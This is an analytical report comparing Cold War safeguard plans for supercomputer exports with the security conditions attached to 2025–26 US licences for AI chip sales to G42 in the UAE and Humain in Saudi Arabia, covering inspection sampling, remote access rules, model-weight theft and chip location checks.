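Goodman and colleagues divided safeguards into "hard" controls, such as locks and passwords, which stop people from using a computer, and "soft" controls, such as logs, which help to detect misuse. Although they were arguing for looser rules on sales to Russia, they thought the hard controls on supercomputers had succeeded in limiting access.

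Logs give a general idea of how people are using a machine, but they are not enough to identify the problem a program is solving. To judge the purpose, an inspector has to combine the log with the program's source code and its input and output data.

Even source code for nuclear weapons design may look like civilian code at first. *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, a history of the weapons laboratories' role in supercomputing, identifies mesh computation and Monte Carlo modelling as the two main kinds of calculation in nuclear weapons design. A mesh computation divides space into small cells and works out how each affects its neighbours. A Monte Carlo calculation follows many particles through random collisions and averages the results. Many weather models also use a mesh, and hospital physicists use Monte Carlo methods to plan radiation treatment. The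 inspector therefore has to check the physics, such as which materials the program describes and at what temperatures and pressures.

Few embassy officials could have done this. Goodman and colleagues proposed another way to provide the expertise at a future computing centre in Russia. Western and Russian scientists would carry out every project together, at least at first, and the main researchers would sit on the commission that supervised the centre. A Western scientist who had worked on a program for months would understand it far better than a visiting inspector. The arrangement would have needed few extra staff, but it could not have covered work that a country wanted to keep private for ordinary commercial reasons.

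### How much time was there to account for?

The Christian Science Monitor put the time needed for a ten-day forecast at five hours in 1986. At that rate, a centre that ran one forecast a day would have had 19 hours left for other work. The X-MP/14 that India received may have taken longer, which would have left fewer hours to monitor.

By the newspaper's figures, a supercomputer was at least 30 times as fast as less powerful machines, so 19 spare hours on it were equivalent to 570 hours, or nearly 24 days, of non-stop computing on a slower machine.

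Suppose the centre divided its day as follows. The division is invented, but each kind of work is ordinary at a forecasting centre.

| Work | Hours a day | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily forecast | 5 | Compare it with the forecast the centre issued |
| Maintenance | 1 | Read the manufacturer's service records |
| Idle time | 4 | Add up the processor time in the log |
| Developing new models | 6 | Study the programs and data |
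| Rerunning past seasons | 8 | Study the programs and data |

An inspector could confirm the first ten hours quickly, but the other 14 hours a day would require judgement. If each job took an hour, those hours would add up to 5,110 jobs a year, too many for an inspector to read.

Inspectors could study a random sample instead. If a tenth of the jobs were forbidden, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one forbidden job. If only one job in a hundred was forbidden, the sample would need about 300 jobs for the same chance. If each job took half a working day to check, two inspectors would need about seven working days for the smaller sample and 15 weeks for the larger.

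The Commerce Department usually sent two agents, who spent two or three weeks covering a whole country or group of countries and had other duties as well. They could not have studied even the smaller sample at every site. The calculation also optimistically assumes that inspectors would recognise every forbidden job they saw.

Staff who worked at the site every day had a much better chance of detecting misuse, because they knew the users and could ask about an unfamiliar program while its author was still in the building.

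### How much did a supercomputer matter to a weapon designer?

Early nuclear weapons needed very little computing by later standards. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, its designers during the Second World War used modified IBM punched-card accounting machines to simulate implosion, the inward blast that compresses a bomb's plutonium core. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, more than 20 years before the first Cray. If a country could build a bomb without a supercomputer, even perfect monitoring of its supercomputers would not stop it.

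American weapons scientists partly agreed. Officials of the national laboratories told GAO that computers mattered less to a weapons programme than some other dual-use goods, and should be a low priority for inspection unless they were very fast. The goods they considered especially sensitive included maraging steel, which a country can use in centrifuges to enrich uranium, and high-speed photographic equipment. In June 1998 an Energy Department study concluded that a new nuclear state would probably produce only simple weapons, and that personal computers were adequate for designing them.

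Personal computers were much faster by then. A 1998 model with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip was rated at 408 Mtops, higher than the X-MP/14 when it arrived in Delhi, so the study does not prove that an ordinary computer of the 1980s would have done equally well. The experience of the 1940s is better evidence for that, and it suggests that a Cray would have saved time in designing a first bomb rather than made the bomb possible.

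Opponents of the sales were more worried about advanced weapons. Gary Milhollin argued in Wisconsin Academy Review that the United States no longer tested any nuclear or missile design until designers had refined it by computer simulation. These designers could simulate the shock wave that sets off a warhead, the chain reaction, and the fusion in a hydrogen bomb.

The Energy Department's study supports this argument for complex weapons, but it too found that good test data mattered even more. China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned further testing. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much. GAO reported that India and Pakistan, which had tested weapons the month before, could now make better use of computers rated between 1,000 and 4,000 Mtops.

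The Delhi X-MP/14 was far below that range, and when it arrived India had data from only one nuclear test, in 1974, so the computer's possible contribution to a nuclear weapon was probably modest. Its possible contribution to missiles is harder to judge. Some of the engineers in Delhi had wanted the Cray for missile work, but when GAO asked the Defense Department and other agencies how particular countries might use powerful computers to develop missiles, they had no information.

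The departments also disagreed about the military importance of computers. Commerce told GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production and that many military tasks ran well enough on computers whose export could not be controlled. When GAO asked for the research behind this, Commerce cited only the Stanford study of 1995. Defense called high-performance computing an enabling technology for modern warfare. Each position suited its department, since Commerce promoted exports and Defense was spending heavily on high-performance computers.

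If the Energy Department was right, monitoring mattered most in China, which had advanced weapons to improve and the test data to make simulation worthwhile. By then, American inspectors had seen one of the 191 powerful computers shipped there in a year. The closest monitoring on record was of a supercomputer in Delhi that a good desktop computer could match within ten years.

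## How do the security conditions on Gulf AI chip licences compare?

In August 2026, after the disputes over Cray had ended, exporters still had to submit a safeguard plan for certain high-performance computers. By then the United States had also approved large sales of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Those approvals also came with security conditions, most of which are secret.

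### From 36 conditions to a standard plan

The regulations listed safeguard conditions until April 2006, when the Bureau of Industry and Security deleted the list because exporters could find a sample plan on its website. The bureau kept the requirement itself, as a single paragraph in the instructions for licence applications.

The sample plan in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* is much shorter than the 1996 list. The buyer had to keep the computer in a secure facility and monitor its security round the clock. Security personnel approved the users, inspected programs when necessary and kept usage logs for at least two years, twice as long as in 1996. American officials could inspect the site on short notice and analyse any program. The buyer also needed permission for any upgrade that made the computer faster, a condition that would have covered upgrades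 like IBM's in Bangalore in 1997.

The sample did not include on-site exporter staff, a quarterly consultant, committees or separate modes for developing and running programs. It still barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The list has a stray comma after "Iran", probably because an editor deleted "Iraq".

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in guidance for exporters that about 90% of licences for tier 3 countries came with the standard plan. Officials looked more closely at universities, research institutions and military buyers, especially if remote users would have full computational access. A bank clerk entering transactions from another city did not have full access, because the clerk could not create, load or run a program. If remote users did have full access, each remote site might have to sign an addendum to the plan.

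### Does the requirement cover AI chips?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, as it stood in August 2026, required a signed plan with any licence application to send a high-performance computer to a tier 3 country, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. Applications to send parts for upgrading a computer in those countries also needed one.

An exporter of AI chips had to submit a purchase order and the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP), the speed measure in the AI chip rules. Commerce generally limited the licence to the quantity on the order. Neither of the paragraphs setting out these requirements mentioned a safeguard plan.

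A large AI system might count as a high-performance computer if its chips did enough 64-bit arithmetic, and the older paragraph could then apply. But none of the published documents on the Gulf sales mentions a safeguard plan, so in practice AI chips have probably fallen outside the old system.

### Approving a data centre in advance

In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to more countries, including the UAE. A year later Commerce offered data centres in such countries a way to avoid a separate licence for each shipment. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out the terms. For AI chips, these terms are the nearest published equivalent of the 1996 list.

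A data centre that wanted the authorisation had to give Commerce, Defense, Energy and State a detailed account of itself:

- its current and potential customers
- any business ties to organisations on American blacklists
- physical security and access rules at each location
- plans for cybersecurity, logging, and the vetting of staff
- how much computing power each use would need
- its network design and its suppliers

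Reviewers also considered whether the host country's government had given assurances about safe and secure use. Such assurances resemble the certificate that a buyer's government had to provide in 1996.

If the four departments approved, they wrote conditions to suit the risk. Examples in the rule include keeping out anyone who worked for a blacklisted organisation, letting American officials inspect the site, and not supplying computing power above set limits to countries of concern. The data centre had to report twice a year which chips it had, how it was using them and who its customers were. It could not pass the chips to another company, even in the same country.

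Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, were not eligible. According to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), Commerce had not publicly named any data centre under the programme when the rule took effect. Commerce's later announcements on Gulf chips do not mention the programme.

The Biden administration went much further in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It also introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* explains that a company that owned its data centres could apply for one "universal" authorisation to build them almost anywhere, but had to limit the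 computing power it placed in each region.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The formal withdrawal took another 18 months. In August 2026 the application instructions still included directions for calculating performance for a country "subject to a per-country TPP allocation".

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

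On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to two state-backed companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which are Blackwell chips. A Reuters report carried by Business Recorder put the value of 35,000 Blackwells at about $1 billion.

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* covers the conditions in two sentences. The approvals depended on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the export bureau was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The department did not publish the requirements themselves. The wording suggests that officials were still discussing at least some details after announcing the approvals. Under the 1996 procedure, by contrast, the buyer signed the plan before the bureau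 issued the licence.

G42 (2025) described more settled terms the next day. It said that its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips and had approval under Commerce Department guidelines. The two accounts are compatible if officials had approved the general system but still had to agree on how it applied to these chips. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wrote on LinkedIn that his company had received "the full export control approvals", according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. Amin's post did not describe any conditions.

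The chips were for data centres with many outside users. G42 was building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster, for the American company OpenAI. The cluster was part of a planned five-gigawatt campus that would provide computing for the wider region. Humain planned to develop data centres in Saudi Arabia with Elon Musk's xAI, including one of 500 megawatts.

American cloud companies also needed licences for the Gulf. Microsoft announced in the same month that Commerce had licensed Nvidia chips for Microsoft's own data centres in the UAE.

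### Licence-free chips in the UAE

Eight months later, Commerce stopped requiring licences for many of these sales. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, these recipients in the UAE could receive advanced AI chips without one:

- government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces
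- G42 and its affiliate Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Other buyers in the UAE still needed a licence or an approval of their own. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) criticised press reports that the rule had made sensitive goods licence-free for the whole country. Exporters also still had to check customers against blacklists, confirm the intended use and keep records, as Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advised.

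The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce gives notice otherwise. According to the rule's preamble, if the two have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list.

The rule sets no conditions on guards, logs, users or inspections at the data centres, and does not make clear whether the secret requirements of November 2025 still bind G42. When the Clinton administration stopped requiring individual licences for slower supercomputers in 1994, the special conditions on machines already delivered lapsed. G42's conditions may have lapsed in the same way, or the company may have promised to keep meeting them in return for its place on the list.

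The commerce secretary decides on a new applicant within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no formal part in this decision to the Defense and Energy departments, two of the three agencies that voted against the Cray for Israel's universities in 1994.

Saudi Arabia received no equivalent exemption under this rule.

### Chinese customers and remote use

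The standard safeguard plan had forbidden remote computational access without permission, but for several years AI chip controls included no general ban on it. The export bureau had issued an opinion in 2009, confirmed in 2014, that selling computing time over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country, unless the data centre's own licence forbade it. The law firm Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

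In May 2026 Commerce confirmed that the licence requirement for chips also covered Chinese-headquartered companies operating outside China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). This stopped a company from avoiding the rules by ordering chips through a foreign branch, but it could still rent them.

A rule of 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. Exporters now need a licence, anywhere in the world, if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which is roughly 760 Nvidia H100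 chips at about 15,800 each. Fewer GB300s would reach the threshold because they are faster.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so a cloud company cannot stay below it by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several sites. The old supercomputer measures did not count machines joined by an ordinary network.

The rule also applies if a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

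The new requirement should apply to G42 and the American companies in the UAE as well. Commerce put it in part 744 of the regulations, which covers forbidden uses and users, and the July rule did not exempt approved recipients from that part.

### The two regimes item by item

For the Gulf sales, the last column gives only what was public by December 2026.

| | Supercomputer safeguard plans | Data-centre programme, 2024 | Gulf approvals, 2025–26 |
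|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of control | One computer at one site | A company's approved locations | A number of chips in 2025, and named recipients in the UAE from July 2026 |
| Operator | The buyer, with the exporter's staff under the fullest plans | The approved company | G42, Humain or an American company |
| Site access | Secure building, and under the 1996 list only essential staff near the machine | Security measures that the company describes and the departments review | Secret |
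| User vetting | Approval of every user, and a ban on certain nationals | Customer lists, and a ban on people who work for blacklisted organisations | Secret, apart from the general rules on blacklisted and Chinese-headquartered customers |
| Logs | Usage logs for one year, later two | A logging plan, and reports every six months | "Reporting requirements" with secret contents |
| Remote use | Only with permission | Part of the business, with limits for countries of concern | Part of the business, with a licence for large Chinese customers since November 2026 |
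| Inspection | American officials on short notice | American officials as necessary | Monitoring by Commerce, but any right to inspect is secret |
| Vendor's leverage | Maintenance and spare parts | Mainly future chips | Mainly future chips |
| Penalties | Loss of the licence and of spare parts, and fines | Loss of the authorisation, and fines | Fines under export law, but any special penalties are secret |

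On paper, the data-centre programme kept many of the old safeguards, including site security, checks on users and American inspections, but it relied much more on the operator's own systems. The 1996 list specified who could change a password, whereas in 2024 Commerce asked the company to describe its procedures and then decided whether they were good enough. This let officials adapt the conditions to new technology, but outsiders cannot tell how strict the conditions were.

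The published Gulf terms are much less detailed than either. A fair comparison is the 1987 agreement on India's Cray, which the US and Indian governments also kept secret.

### Thousands of chips instead of one machine

An inspector could see at a glance that a Cray was still there, but G42's approval covers up to 35,000 chips, which would fill nearly 490 racks at the 72 GB300s per rack that Nvidia sells. A full rack would be hard to steal because it is heavy and needs a lot of power and cooling, but a thief could remove individual parts or divert a shipment before it reached the data centre.

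Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 100 of the 35,000 were missing, worth about $3 million at the price Reuters gave, a random check of about 1,030 serial numbers, or 3% of the total, would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Two inspectors could probably do this in a few days if the operator kept good records. The six-monthly inventories in the data-centre programme would have given them a list to check against.

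It is much harder to account for what the chips are doing. The Delhi Cray arrived with one processor, so its users had at most 24 processor-hours a day. With 35,000 chips, there are 840,000 chip-hours a day. A Chinese customer could reach the threshold in the November rule with 760 H100s, about 2% of a data centre with 35,000 of them.

A cloud company rents computing power to customers who may be training a chatbot, designing a drug or testing a self-driving car, so its computers have no single purpose like weather forecasting. The company has no right or wish to read all its customers' programs, and businesses would hesitate to rent if the operator or an American official could open their files. The Israeli university network raised the same difficulty in 1994 on a much smaller scale.

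The AI rules focus more on who the customer is than on what it computes. They also define a suspect customer differently from the supercomputer plans, which went by nationality. The November 2026 rule goes by where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so it would flag an American engineer at a Chinese company's subsidiary but not a Chinese engineer at an American company.

This makes the rule easier to apply to a business with thousands of users, who would otherwise all have to show passports. It also gives a Chinese company a reason to use a foreign one as a front. An operator might see only a new firm in Singapore with a bank account and a plausible website, and the exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use.

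### What leverage does Nvidia have?

A cloud company depends on its supplier much less than a Cray's owner did. It employs its own technicians and keeps thousands of spare chips in service, so one failure has little effect. Nvidia and the US government could refuse repairs and software updates after a violation, but the data centre would take years to deteriorate.

The prospect of more chips probably gives Washington greater leverage. On the day Humain was approved to buy 35,000 chips, it announced that it planned to buy 600,000 from Nvidia, so the approval covered about 6% of what it wanted. G42 wants enough chips to fill a five-gigawatt campus. Both companies know that a scandal over Chinese access could stop them from getting the rest.

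India was in a similar position in 1987, when it accepted a smaller Cray and expected better ones to follow. This leverage works only while the buyer wants more than it has and cannot get it elsewhere. Commerce gave up some of its leverage over the UAE in July 2026 by letting approved companies buy without a licence or a limit on numbers. For G42, the expiry date restores part of that leverage.

### Theft of model weights

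Supercomputer safeguards did not have to deal with the theft of AI models. A spy needed continuing access to a Cray to use its computing power. He could take the results of a calculation away on tape, but they usually covered only one question about one design. The weights of an AI model take thousands of chips months to produce, and anyone who copies them can then run the model elsewhere for any purpose.

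A model's weights can be stolen quickly. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take less than 14 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 billion bits per second. A large data centre transmits so much data that a transfer of this size might not stand out.

Guards and fences help only against physical intruders, so protecting model weights also requires encryption, limits on how fast data can leave, and control over the few administrators who can reach the files. The cybersecurity and personnel plans in the 2024 programme would cover some of this. The diffusion rule went further by making the weights subject to export control, but Commerce formally removed that control in November 2026.

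This makes the choice of tenant important. If OpenAI trains or runs its best models at Stargate UAE, it has strong reasons of its own to protect the weights, whatever G42 promised the American government. Cray had no comparable secret inside the computer in Delhi. But the most valuable weights would then be in a foreign company's building abroad, and none of the published Gulf conditions mentions model weights.

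### Checking where a chip is

US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and would require exporters to tell the Commerce Department about signs of diversion. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, also recommended exploring location verification.

One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Beijing is about 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so the round trip between a server in Abu Dhabi and a chip in Beijing would take at least 40 milliseconds.

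Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer, so a result that places the chip nearby is more reliable than one that places it far away. The method depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracted the key, a computer in Abu Dhabi could answer in place of a chip running in Beijing.

The July 2026 rule on the UAE does not require such checks, and Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule does not list them among that rule's changes. Commerce may have privately required them of G42 or Humain.

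Location checks would have prevented little of the misuse that officials feared in the 1980s, since nobody doubted where the Delhi Cray was. Location checks would do more for AI chips, which smugglers can resell, and would save inspectors many visits. But they do not help against remote users, because a chip in Abu Dhabi stays at its approved location while a Chinese company rents it.

### Are the Gulf conditions adequate?

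Supporters of the sales point to the UAE's record as a partner. Commerce justified the July rule by citing the country's military cooperation against Iran and its system of export controls. An American export control officer is also stationed there. The UAE's ambassador in Washington took the November 2025 approval as a sign of confidence (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). There is also a commercial case for the sales, because the July rule created opportunities for American companies to earn revenue (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

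The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) makes a strategic argument for selling the chips. It describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon" that depends on the total computing power each side can use, and regards the Gulf as the main place for the United States to add more. This argument supports light conditions only if China gets little benefit from the chips, which depends on how well the conditions work.

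The institute also wanted Commerce to publish the "rigorous" requirements as part of a clear plan for exports to the region. Publication would let other buyers prepare and let outsiders judge whether the requirements are rigorous. The government may have reasons to keep some details private, since a precise description of a data centre's defences would help an attacker. That concern hardly applies to how often the company reports, how long it keeps its logs or whether Americans can inspect it. Commerce published rules on all three for supercomputers in 1996.

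Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it and its possible national security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article, focuses on the rule's promise to "favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company with ties to President Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment. The promise did not put MGX on the licence-free list, but it gave licensing officials advance guidance to favour approval.

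The government's actions in November 2026 are better evidence that the earlier controls had a weakness. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that remote arrangements in third countries could circumvent the restrictions on chips. The secret conditions on G42 and Humain may already have prevented this at their sites, in which case the new rule changed little for them.

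American officials seem to worry mainly that China will get the chips or use them remotely, much as they once worried about the Soviet Union. They seem less worried about how the UAE itself will use the chips, since they exempted its armed forces from licensing. It therefore makes more sense to trust G42 with its own compliance than it would have made to trust an Indian rocket laboratory. A dishonest or careless operator could still give a Chinese customer access, and the public has no way to check.

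Commerce must decide by 6 April 2027 whether to let G42's and Core42's approval expire, and it could explain its view then.
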